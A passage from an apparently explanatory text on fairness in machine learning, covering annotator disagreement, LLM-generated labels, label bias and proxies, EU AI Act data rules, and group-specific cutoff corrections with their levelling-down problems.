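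One version of DICES, a dataset for judging whether chatbots' replies are safe, contains only 350 conversations, but 123 people rated each one. If a group makes up 20% of the raters, about 25 of its members rate every conversation, enough to estimate an objection rate of 90% to within about 12 percentage points. With the usual five raters, each conversation would have one rater from the group on average, and often none. Xu and colleagues found low agreement in these ratings, 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters' demographics explained little of the disagreement, which suggests that people disagree about safety largely for personal reasons.

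Neither dataset protects anyone if the developer averages all the ratings at the end. At a minimum, the developer should check how often the reward model agrees with each group's choices before using it. The reward model in the joke example would agree with 70% of the larger group's choices and 10% of the smaller group's, while the overall figure of 58% would look merely mediocre. (What preference training leaves behind in the finished chatbot is a further question, since the developer can no longer inspect it rating by rating.)

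### Labels that models suggest or write

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly use language models to suggest labels for people to confirm, or to label the data without human involvement.

Showing annotators a model's suggested labels saves time, but the annotators no longer work independently. Suppose the 2019 tweet classifier, which wrongly flagged 46% of harmless tweets in African American English and 9% in white-aligned English, suggested labels for a new dataset, and annotators accepted half of its wrong suggestions. About 23% of harmless tweets in African American English would then be labelled offensive, compared with 4.5% in white-aligned English. Agreement between annotators, the usual check on quality, would rise because they had all seen the same suggestions, even though the labels had got worse. A builder can measure the effect by hiding the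 suggestion on a random tenth of the items and comparing the answers given with and without it for each group.

When a model labels data by itself, its answers match some people's judgements more closely than others'. To represent a particular group, some builders use *sociodemographic prompting*, telling the model to answer as, say, a Black woman with a college degree. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this on 23 openly available models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They used 7,210 English texts that 971 people had rated on five-point scales for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness.

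They compared the whole spread of ratings, because an average can hide a difference. For one comment, the four men gave ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3 on a five-point scale of offensiveness, while the four women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both averages are 2.5, but the women were far more divided. The researchers measured how much of one spread they would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn it into the other. They converted this distance into a similarity score:

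similarity = 1 − distance / 4

Here the men's ratings would have to move by an average of one step to match the women's, so the distance is 1 and the similarity is 0.75.

When the prompt didn't mention demographics, every model's answers were closest to those of annotators with a college degree, and most models matched white annotators better than Black or Asian ones. They matched men and women about equally well. A builder who uses such a model as a neutral annotator therefore favours certain people's views without choosing to.

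Adding a profile helped almost all the *base* models, which have learned only to continue text. Most builders use *instruction-tuned* models, which are trained further to follow requests, and for these the average effect was close to zero. But the profile moved these models closer to white annotators, men, and people with a high school education or a college degree, and further from Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. The losses were largest for offensiveness, where similarity fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women. A fall of 0.074 equals moving an extra 30% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction.

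The models seem to have relied on expectations about each group. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black person raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators rated emails slightly less polite than average, while the models rated them more polite when told to answer as an Asian person. Larger models predicted people's ratings better overall, but a profile did not help them any more than it helped small models.

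These results cover three tasks in English, models of at most 70 billion parameters, and only about six human ratings per text. They may not hold for the largest commercial models, although earlier tests by Mohammadi and colleagues included commercial models of the time and also found little benefit. Telling GPT-4o to adopt a persona changed its accuracy at spotting sexism from 76% to 75% in English and from 75% to 77% in Spanish.

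Xu and colleagues are more hopeful. They used models given personas to fill in ratings for groups with few human annotators, and found the generated ratings moderately close to real ones. This is compatible with the other results. A model that recognises obviously rude comments will agree fairly well with every group, but it can still be wrong about how one group differs from the rest, which is what the generated ratings are supposed to capture.

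Asking one model several times doesn't produce a panel of annotators either. Instruction-tuned models put most of their probability on one or two answers, so repeated runs mostly return the same opinion. Model-written labels are most useful for items on which people from different groups already agree. For other items, Occhipinti and colleagues advise against using prompts instead of recruiting people from the groups concerned. A few hundred human labels are often most useful in the test set, where comparing them with the model-written labels can reveal whose judgements the model got wrong.

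## Checking the data for missing people, wrong labels and proxies

Before training the final model, a team can check its dataset for missing people, for labels that are wrong more often in one group, and for features that reveal the protected attribute. To find missing people, the team mostly compares each group's share of the records with its share of the people the model will be used on. It should repeat this after every cleaning step, because cleaning can remove people too. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) describes both problems in fairness research itself, where some groups never appear in the datasets and researchers drop others while preparing the data.

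Wrong labels are harder to find, because the dataset doesn't contain the right ones. In Adult, the 1994 census data that Li and colleagues used, 31% of the men and 11% of the women had an income above $50,000. If income stands in for skill, this gap could mean that a smaller share of the women were skilled. The figures would be the same if men and women were equally skilled and 64% of the skilled women had the wrong label (1 − 0.114/0.313). As with the college's test scores, the team can't tell from the records alone which is true, so it needs an outside source of truth.

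### Planting faults in the training data

Researchers can learn which data faults do the most damage by deliberately introducing them. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon and colleagues did this in eight settings, using seven datasets, one of them twice. They set aside 10% or 15% of each dataset for testing and introduced faults only in the rest. They trained models without fairness constraints or access to the protected attribute, and repeated each experiment 10 times.

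One kind of fault removed records of the disadvantaged group, and the other changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. The table shows the equal opportunity gap, which is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. The models are logistic regressions for the first six rows and neural networks for the two sets of medical images.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy strength |
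|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income), unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS (not reoffending), Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (low violent crime), communities classed as non-white | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
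| German (good credit), people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), people with dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the disadvantaged group barely changed the gap in most settings. Even on Adult, removing 80% of the women widened it only from 0.08 to 0.09, and it reached 0.21 only when no women were left. The likely reason is that the same rule works for both groups. If schooling and working hours predict income in much the same way for men and women, a model can learn the rule from men alone. A shared rule won't work where a feature means different things in different groups, and it may not work for tasks like the face analysis tested in *Gender Shades*. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the result as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

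Wrong labels did much more damage than missing people. Flipping 20% of women's positive labels in the Adult dataset widened the gap as much as removing every woman. Flipping all of them cut the women's true positive rate from 53% to 5%, while the men's rate stayed at about 60%.

COMPAS is only an apparent exception. The gap was slightly smaller with every positive flipped than with none, but the true positive rate had fallen from 85% to 22% for white defendants and from 68% to 7% for Black defendants. A support vector classifier, another type of model, had a true positive rate of zero for both groups and therefore no gap. This is an extreme case of *levelling down*, reaching equality by making results worse for the better-served group, which a team would miss if it looked only at the gap.

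### Why strong proxies make wrong labels worse

The last column of the table, proxy strength, helps explain why the damage varies so much. Ceccon and colleagues measured it by training a second model to guess each person's group from the other features. The figure is the probability that this model ranks a random member of one group and a random member of the other in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adult has strong proxies for sex partly because it lists many people as a husband or a wife.

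Suppose a model learns the recorded labels as well as its features allow. Write p for the probability that a person with certain features is truly positive, and f for the share of the disadvantaged group's positives that someone has flipped. Let q be the probability that a true positive with those features belongs to the disadvantaged group. The model's score is then

score = p × (1 − f × q)

For example, a man and a woman each have a 60% chance of being truly positive, the cutoff is 50%, and 20% of truly positive women are wrongly labelled negative. With perfect proxies, q is 1 for the woman and 0 for the man. Her score drops to 48% and his stays at 60%, so only she is refused. With no proxies, q is the same for everyone. If it is 30%, both scores drop to about 56% and both people pass.

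If all of the women's positive labels are flipped to negative, a model with perfect proxies for sex gives the woman a score of zero and still gives the man 60%. Without proxies, both scores fall to 42%, and the model refuses both people. Something similar happened with COMPAS, which has weak proxies.

When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features that most revealed group membership from Adult and Folktables, one at a time, flipped labels widened the gap less. A team that suspects its labels are wrong may therefore gain from removing a strong proxy, though it loses the other information that feature carried. The formula also shows that removing proxies spreads part of the error to the other group without correcting it. Strong proxies do little harm if the labels are right. The chest X-rays reveal sex almost perfectly, but the gap on the original data was only 0.01.

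### Is it better to leave a group out?

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that even slightly biased labels can make it better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training. In six of the eight settings, excluding the group gave a smaller average gap than including it when 20% of its positive labels were flipped to negative.

The evidence for this is weak. In five of those six settings, the improvement is smaller than its own standard deviation. On the German credit data, for example, it is 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.17. Averages over 10 runs vary less than single runs, so some of these improvements may be real, but a team that trains one model can't count on them. The exception is Adult with unmarried people as the disadvantaged group, where the gap shrank by 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.06. But leaving unmarried people out also shrank the gap by 0.07 when nobody had flipped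 any labels, so bad labels explain only about half of the benefit.

The results also depend on the type of model. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, leaving women out of the Adult training data produced a gap of 0.30, compared with 0.20 when they were included but 20% of their positive labels were flipped. On the Crime data, omission produced the smaller gap, 0.16 compared with 0.42 for flipped labels.

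Ceccon and colleagues call their test data "unbiased", but explain that they mean random samples of the original datasets. The COMPAS labels still record new arrests, with all the faults of arrest data. The experiments therefore show the effect of adding errors to existing ones, but cannot show how large the gap would be if the labels were correct.

In practice a team would rarely face this choice. It can't know that 20% of a group's positives are wrong without checking some labels, and it can then correct those labels or pay for better ones.

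### Three measurements and what else could explain them

Teams usually have no clean version of their data to test against, so Ceccon and colleagues also propose a *Data Bias Profile*, a set of measurements that need only the dataset.

*Representation difference* (RD) is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's. In the Adult dataset, 68% of the records are for men and 32% are for women, so the RD for sex is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. That is a warning sign if the model will be used on equal numbers of men and women, but it would accurately reflect a workforce that is 68% men.

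*Separation difference* (SD) is meant to detect label bias. The team trains an ordinary classifier and tests how well it ranks people with positive labels above people with negative ones. Write a for the advantaged group, d for the disadvantaged group, + and − for recorded positives and negatives, and P(a⁺ > d⁻) for the probability that a random positive from a scores higher than a random negative from d. Then

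SD = ½ × [P(a⁺ > d⁻) − P(d⁺ > a⁻)] + ½ × [P(a⁺ > a⁻) − P(d⁺ > d⁻)]

Suppose the classifier ranks positive men above 94% of negative women and 90% of negative men, and positive women above 80% of negative men and 88% of negative women. SD is ½ × 0.14 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.08. This is the difference between the average share of negatives that positive men outrank (92%) and the share that positive women outrank (84%), counting negatives of both sexes equally.

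Random errors in women's labels could cause this, since nothing in the features would predict them. Features that are less informative about women, such as results from a test designed for men, could also cause it. So could a real difference in base rates, because a classifier that correctly gives women lower scores on average will also rank many positive women lower. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

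SD can also miss label bias. Suppose assessors always demand 10 more points from women than from men. A good classifier with strong proxies for sex could learn this rule and predict every recorded label correctly. All four probabilities would be 1 and SD would be zero, although many women's labels were wrong. SD is therefore worse at detecting consistent prejudice than careless errors.

The last column of the table gives *proxy strength* (sAUC). A high value shows that the features reveal the group, but not whether they do so for a good reason. For example, chest X-rays reveal sex because men and women have different bodies.

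When the researchers introduced one kind of fault at a time, each measure generally rose with the fault it was meant to detect and stayed fairly flat under the others. SD barely responded on COMPAS, though, where flipped labels reduced overall accuracy the most. A team has a harder task than the researchers did, because it gets a single reading and doesn't know what that reading would have been without the fault.

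Nobody has set thresholds for these measures, so they are most useful for comparing datasets or versions of a dataset. Adult had high SD and strong proxies for marital status, while Folktables had little of either for race. As one would expect from these profiles, removing the most revealing feature made the model much fairer on Adult and changed almost nothing on Folktables.

### Finding suspect labels in images

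*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for finding which labels to look at, which a measurement for a whole dataset can't do. In segmentation, a model marks the pixels that belong to an object, such as a patch of diseased skin, and the label is an outline that someone drew. Annotators may draw outlines too tightly on dark skin, for example, because the edges are harder to see.

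The program uses cross-validation to get a prediction for every image from a model that never saw that image's label. It flags a pixel when the model confidently disagrees with the label. "Confidently" means that the model's probability for its answer is at least as high as its average probability for pixels with that label. For each image, the program then calculates

label error rate = flagged pixels / pixels inside either outline
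direction = (extra pixels − missing pixels) / pixels inside either outline

The annotator and the model each outline the diseased area. If the model marks 1,000 pixels as diseased, the annotator's outline covers only 900 of them, and the program flags the other 100, the error rate is 10% and the direction is −10%, which means the annotator's label is too small. The ratio of two groups' average error rates shows whether suspect labels are concentrated in one group.

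Parikh and colleagues tried this on 30,000 photographs of faces, shrinking the outlines for some of the women and leaving the men's alone. The women's error rate was 3.1% with no shrinking, 9.3% when a quarter of their outlines were shrunk and 15.0% when half were. The men's stayed near 3%, and the direction was correctly negative.

The usual score, which compares the model's outlines with the recorded ones, was misleading. When the share of shrunken outlines rose from half to three-quarters, the gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points on that score, but grew from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against the correct outlines.

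The method worked less well when all of the women's outlines were too small, because the model learned to draw small outlines for women and its outlines no longer differed from the labels. The method also can't show why the model's output and the labels differ. In one set of skin images, the error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers changed anything. The annotators may have been less careful with darker skin, or the lesions may have been harder for the model to detect. Parikh and colleagues therefore treat the figures as signs of possible bias and recommend confirming them with experts or a small set of verified labels.

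### Having experts relabel a sample

Independent experts can provide the outside evidence that the other checks lack. The team draws a random sample of recorded positives and negatives from each group and gives it to experts who did not produce the original labels to label again. These experts shouldn't see the original labels or any model's prediction, and where the task allows, they shouldn't know the person's group. If two experts label each record, the team can measure how often experts disagree. The team can add records that a program has flagged but should analyse them separately, because they can't show how common errors are in the rest of the data.

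Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people from each of two groups, with 400 recorded positives in group A and 100 in group B. Experts relabel 200 random negatives from each group and judge that 10 (5%) of group A's and 30 (15%) of group B's are really positive. The difference is 10 percentage points, give or take about 6. Applied to all the recorded negatives, these rates imply 30 missed positives in group A and 135 in group B. If the recorded positives are all correct, the labels miss 7% of group A's true positives (30 of 430) and 57% of group B's (135 of 235). Here, a 15% error rate among group B's recorded negatives means that most of its true positives have the wrong label, well beyond the 20% that widened the gap on Adult.

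The experts who relabel a sample have to judge the trait the team cares about. Experts asked only to verify the hospital bills used as a measure of illness would have found the bills correct. Experts may also share the original annotators' prejudices, and they cannot find out whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Where relabelling works, the team can keep the sample and use it later to test whether a correction to the model's outputs helped.

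### Documenting what the team found

Later users of the dataset need to know the results of these checks. Standard forms for recording them include *datasheets*, *data cards* and the *Dataset Nutrition Label*. Most of these forms are filled in with written descriptions, and Ceccon and colleagues suggest adding the Data Bias Profile. The documentation should also include the results of any relabelling, the sample size and who did the relabelling.

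The record should also cover how the team prepared the data. Simson found that many fairness papers don't document this, and that the rest prepare their data in quite different ways. In a case study, such differences significantly affected measures of fairness. Five yes-or-no decisions about cleaning allow 32 versions of the same dataset, and a careless or dishonest team could publish only the version that looks fairest. Simson recommends a *multiverse analysis*, which means running many reasonable combinations of these decisions and reporting the whole range of results.

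### What EU law asks of training data

In the European Union, some of this checking will become a legal duty. Its AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Developers, which the Act calls "providers", must have suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and must state their assumptions about what the data measure.

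Article 10 also requires providers to examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in predictive policing. Providers must take appropriate measures against the biases they find, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The article does not prescribe a particular measurement or set a number for "sufficiently representative".

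Checking for bias often requires sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which European privacy law normally restricts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the rule on this from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they meet these conditions:

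- Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use of the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonyms, and controls and documents who has access.
- Nobody outside the organisation receives or sees them.
- The provider deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed them.

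Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI, but does not require them to look for bias. It already applies, so that providers can prepare. A team that relies on it and sends records to outside experts for relabelling will have to keep the sensitive group data in-house and compare the groups after the new labels come back.

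Article 10 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission acknowledged that the European standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline. Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

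## Correcting outputs when the recorded labels can be trusted

Suppose a lender has checked its labels and trusts that everyone recorded as repaying did repay and everyone recorded as defaulting did default. Its model may still recognise good borrowers less reliably in one group, perhaps because that group is small or the features are less informative about its members. The lender can address this after training through *output correction*, which changes the model's scores, cutoffs or answers but not the model itself. This is useful if a vendor built the model and the lender can't retrain it. The best-known method comes from a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues, which introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds.

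### Setting a cutoff for each group

The method requires past applicants whose scores, groups and outcomes the lender knows. Suppose a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, so that lending is profitable above a score of 75%. At that cutoff, the lender accepts 800 of the 1,000 people in group A who would repay, a true positive rate of 80%, and 300 of the 500 in group B, a rate of 60%.

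To close the gap, the lender can lower group B's cutoff to about 57%, accepting refused applicants from the highest score down until 400 of the 500 repayers have loans. This adds 150 borrowers, of whom 100 repay and 50 default. If a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses three, the lender gains 100 units and loses 150, a net loss of 50.

It could also raise group A's cutoff, or move both. Hardt and colleagues' method finds the cheapest combination:

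minimise 3 × (defaulters accepted) + 1 × (repayers refused), subject to equal true positive rates

Each common rate determines one cutoff per group and one total cost, so the program only has to search the possible rates. The table shows three of these rates.

| Common true positive rate | Group A, compared with before | Group B, compared with before | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No change | 100 more repayers and 50 more defaulters accepted | −50 |
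| 70% | 100 fewer repayers and 25 fewer defaulters accepted | 50 more repayers and 20 more defaulters accepted | −35 |
| 60% | 200 fewer repayers and 40 fewer defaulters accepted | No change | −80 |

Of these, 70% results in the smallest financial loss, but it also means refusing 100 people in group A who would have repaid. This side effect has become the main moral objection to the method.

### Randomising between two cutoffs

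Equalized odds is harder to reach, because the false positive rates have to match as well and a single cutoff determines both rates. Suppose one cutoff in group B gives a true positive rate of 72% and a false positive rate of 20%. The scores are more informative in group A, and no single cutoff there gives that pair. But a strict cutoff gives rates of 50% and 4%, and a lenient one gives 94% and 36%. If the lender accepts everyone in group A above the strict cutoff, refuses everyone below the lenient one and tosses a coin for each person in between, the group's rates are the averages of those pairs, 72% and 20%.

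The lender has deliberately made its decisions about group A worse. A single cutoff between those two cutoffs might have accepted 85% of the repayers and the same share of defaulters, 20%. Equalized odds limits the accuracy of decisions about every group to what is possible for the group that the model predicts least well.

A vendor may supply only yes-or-no answers. The lender then picks two probabilities for each group: u, the chance of approving someone the model approved, and v, the chance of approving someone it refused. The new rates are

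new TPR = u × TPR + v × (1 − TPR)
new FPR = u × FPR + v × (1 − FPR)

Two groups give four numbers to choose. The loss and the rates are both linear in these numbers, so standard linear programming software can find the best values.

A random decision is hard to defend to the person it goes against. Two applicants with identical files can get different answers, and a clerk who dislikes one result could run the program again. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, proved that equalized odds is generally unattainable without randomness, but they also worry about using chance in high-stakes decisions. A lender can often avoid randomness by tolerating a small gap in error rates between groups, or by requiring only equal opportunity, which needs no randomness if the scores are fine-grained.

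Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups and an imagined lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. They measured each rule's profit against the most the lender could earn with no fairness requirement. One cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% of this maximum, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. (They counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than default on a new loan, so these percentages are illustrations and not estimates for a real bank.)

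They argue that the cost is worth accepting because it gives the lender an incentive to improve the model. With one cutoff for everyone, the model's weakness harms good borrowers in a poorly predicted group, who are refused loans. Equal opportunity shifts much of that burden to the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better features. They also advise trying better features and more data first, and correcting the outputs only when that is no longer possible.

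### When correction is nearly the best anyone could do

Hardt and colleagues proved that if a model's scores are ideal, a lender can do as well by correcting the model's outputs as by building fairness into its training. An ideal score is the exact probability of repayment, given the applicant's group and everything in the applicant's file. If two members of a group have the same ideal score, nothing else in their files helps to predict which of them will repay. A rule that uses only the score and the group can therefore match the error rates of any fair rule that uses the whole file.

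Real scores are never exact, but the result degrades gradually:

cost of corrected model ≤ cost of best fair model + 2√2 × d

At any cutoff, the share of a group's repayers who score above it may differ between the real scores and the ideal ones, and so may the share of its defaulters. The largest of these differences across all groups and cutoffs is d. If d is 0.02 and every mistake costs 1, the corrected model makes at most 5.7 more mistakes per 100 decisions than the best fair model. This guarantee is only relative, since the best fair model may itself be poor when the features are weak.

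### A model that discards what the correction needs

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which the correction fails completely. The case depends on a small number, ε, set here to 0.05. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans, and 950 people in group 1 would repay but only 50 in group 0 would. Besides group membership, the file has one feature, say a savings record, that correctly predicts the outcome for 90% of repayers and 90% of defaulters in both groups.

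One fair rule is to approve everyone who has the savings record. It accepts 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in each group, so it satisfies equalized odds with an error rate of 10%. But group membership predicts repayment correctly 95% of the time, and when it disagrees with the savings record, it is more often right. A model trained only to minimize errors will therefore ignore savings, approve everyone in group 1 and refuse everyone in group 0. Its error rate is 5%, but it violates equalized odds as much as a model can.

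The lender now tries to correct the outputs. All 1,000 people in group 1 have the output "yes", so it doesn't distinguish the 950 repayers from the 50 defaulters. In the formulas above, TPR and FPR are both 1 in group 1, so both new rates equal u. In group 0, both new rates equal v. Equalized odds then requires u = v, which gives every applicant the same chance of a loan regardless of what is in the file, and the error rate is 50%. No adjustment of the outputs can recover the information in the savings record, because the outputs never depended on it.

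This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about probabilities and not yes-or-no answers. A model that reported exact probabilities would have kept the information:

| | With savings record | Without savings record |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 99.4% | 67.9% |
| Group 0 | 32.1% | 0.6% |

The lender gets the fair rule back exactly by setting a cutoff of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0. This is a reason to ask vendors for scores as well as decisions.

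Scores don't always help, though. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues limit the model to very few features. The trained model again uses group membership and drops the other feature, this time even when it is trained to estimate probabilities. Tang and Zhang later proved a general result for yes-or-no outputs: with the same objective and the same fairness requirement, including the requirement in training does at least as well as imposing it afterwards. That result concerns the best possible fair model, but Woodworth and colleagues also proved that finding such a model can be computationally intractable, so a real training program may fall short of it. They suggest requiring approximate fairness in training, then correcting the outputs using data set aside for the purpose.

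### Testing 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models to see how often the bad case occurs in practice. They ran 11 tests on six datasets, mostly American census surveys, with tasks such as predicting income, employment or health insurance coverage. Each test involved 1,000 models, with 50 versions of each of 20 methods. Four of the methods were ordinary types of model, and the other 16 combined these with techniques for making the data or the training fairer.

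They thought earlier comparisons had been unfair to output correction for two reasons. First, researchers usually made the correction achieve exact equality between groups while letting rival methods leave a gap. If a model trained for fairness is 78% accurate with a gap of 5 percentage points, and a corrected ordinary model is 77% accurate with no gap, neither is clearly better. Second, a rival method could perform better simply because it started from a better model.

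Cruz and Hardt address this with *unprocessing*, which resets each group's cutoff in the model trained for fairness to make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. If that model then reaches 80% accuracy and the ordinary model reaches 81% without its correction, the ordinary model has the better scores. They then correct the ordinary model only as far as a 5-point gap and compare its accuracy with the 78%.

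In every test, the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing was corrected to a range of gaps, and it matched or beat all the other models at every gap, within the margin of statistical error. Correction was also quick, whereas one popular fair-training method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was based on.

This is strong evidence that a lender should try correction first on data of this kind. It's weaker evidence against the alternatives than it looks, because on three of the five census tasks the winning model was produced by a fairness technique. The technique gave more accurate scores, possibly just because it used more computing, and Cruz and Hardt then corrected those scores.

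The result is compatible with Woodworth and colleagues' example, which proves that correction can fail but doesn't show how often. The winning models all used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and tends to estimate probabilities well on tables of data. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the scores were close enough to ideal for the theorem to apply. They didn't test images or text. They measured both accuracy and fairness against the recorded labels. This is reasonable when a survey asks people whether they have a job, but it doesn't show how well correction works when labels are wrong more often for one group.

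### Eight evaluations with an off-the-shelf tool

Most organisations would use existing software. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) reports tests of the cutoff tool in Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit. The eight evaluations covered areas such as criminal justice, law school admissions, lending and healthcare. Each used two or three types of model, for a total of 21 pairs of model and dataset. The main measure was the largest difference between any two groups' rates of positive predictions.

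When the tool aimed for demographic parity, it reduced the difference in 9 of the 14 pairs that started above 0.2. In 3 of the 4 that started below 0.05, it made the difference larger. The obvious reading is that correction works about two-thirds of the time on unfair models and backfires on fair ones, but Narla's own checks change this picture considerably:

- Some groups were tiny. The COMPAS test data included one Native American defendant, so that group's rate could only be 0% or 100%. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the tool helped in 13 of the 14 pairs.
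- The tool chose its cutoffs on the same records that had trained the model. Random forests nearly memorise their training records, so their scores on those records are misleading. In the remaining failure, on student grades, the difference had grown from 0.235 to 0.363. With cutoffs chosen on separate records, it fell to 0.007.
- Two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data. Counting it once turns 9 of 14 into 6 of 11 or 7 of 12.

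The evidence of harm to nearly fair models is thin because it comes from only four pairs on two lending datasets, and one pair compares types of business, not people. The three increases were from 0.005 to 0.016, from 0.009 to 0.031 and from 0.018 to 0.019. A lender would still be wise to measure the gap before correcting it, since an unneeded correction has no benefit and may do harm.

The most worrying result came from data on Lending Club, an online lender. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction the ratio was 0.97, but the share of borrowers predicted to default had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, when only 20% actually defaulted. Part of the increase came from the tool's settings, which also changed what counted as a good decision, and Narla did not separate the two effects. Still,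 a lender that acted on these predictions would have reached equality by refusing far more people of every income, and no one could have seen this from the ratio alone.

### Levelling down

Philosophers call this the *levelling-down objection*, which Derek Parfit made famous. If equality is good in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, even though it would help nobody. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that fairness methods do something similar by default, because most of them define fairness as a small gap between groups and then preserve as much accuracy as they can.

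Cancer screening is one of their examples. Suppose a model catches 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B, with 1,000 cancers in each. The hospital can equalise the rates at 70% by missing 200 more cancers in group A, which helps nobody in group B. It can also equalise them at 90% by lowering the cutoff for group B, which finds 200 more cancers but sends more healthy people for further tests. Both options satisfy equal opportunity. A program that minimises total loss may choose either one, or something in between, and it has no instruction to avoid harming group A.

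Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the demand for equality with *minimum rate constraints*, which might require the model to catch at least 85% of cancers in every group. They call this "levelling up". In the loan example, a floor of 80% would rule out the row of the table that costs the lender least. Under the floor, 150 more people who would repay get loans than in that row, but 55 more borrowers default, which damages their credit records, and the lender loses another 15 units.

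*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) instead suggests still requiring equal average benefit across groups, but adding a floor for each group based on how well it did before any correction. The floor rules out levelling down by definition, but sometimes no available cutoffs satisfy both conditions, so one has to be dropped.

The problem remains if the lender only changes what it equalises. Some philosophers care about how many people have enough, or about how the worst-off fare, and a developer could compare groups on either measure. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that equalising these measures can still lead to levelling down. If the same share of each group must have enough, a developer can comply by lowering the share in all of them. A floor for each group avoids this because it does not compare groups.

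Defenders of equal error rates can reply that a court or a hospital owes each group the same protection from its mistakes, whether or not equality makes anyone better off. On this view, the harm to group A is a reason to look for another solution but doesn't prove that unequal errors were acceptable. This seems right, but it is much easier to accept for a court deciding whom to jail than for a hospital that has a working test and would have to miss cancers on purpose.

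If a program has only 100 places and gives ten more to group B, group A must lose ten, whatever method the program uses. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates losses like this from the pure waste that the fairness method itself causes, for example by leaving places empty.

Regulators can make the same mistake. Under a legal settlement, Meta adjusts which users see certain advertisements so that the audience better matches the mix of people eligible to see them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the differences measured under the settlement. It also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities, and the settlement's targets did not prevent this.

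Courts have not been consistent about levelling down either. In 1971 the US Supreme Court let the city of Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. In 2019 the European Union's Court of Justice considered an Austrian law that made Good Friday a paid holiday only for members of certain churches. It ruled that until Austria changed the law, private employers had to offer other workers the same benefit.

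### Knowing each person's group

A lender can fit group cutoffs using only totals for each group, but to apply them it must know the group of every new applicant. Many people, like most of the pymetrics applicants, don't state their race. A lender could guess race from names and addresses, but then some people would face the wrong cutoff. Once applicants learn that the cutoff depends on their answer, some will have a reason to lie.

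The EU's AI Act requires deleting sensitive data once a bias has been corrected. That requirement is easier to meet with a one-time repair to a training set than with a cutoff that depends on every applicant's ethnic origin for as long as the model is in use.

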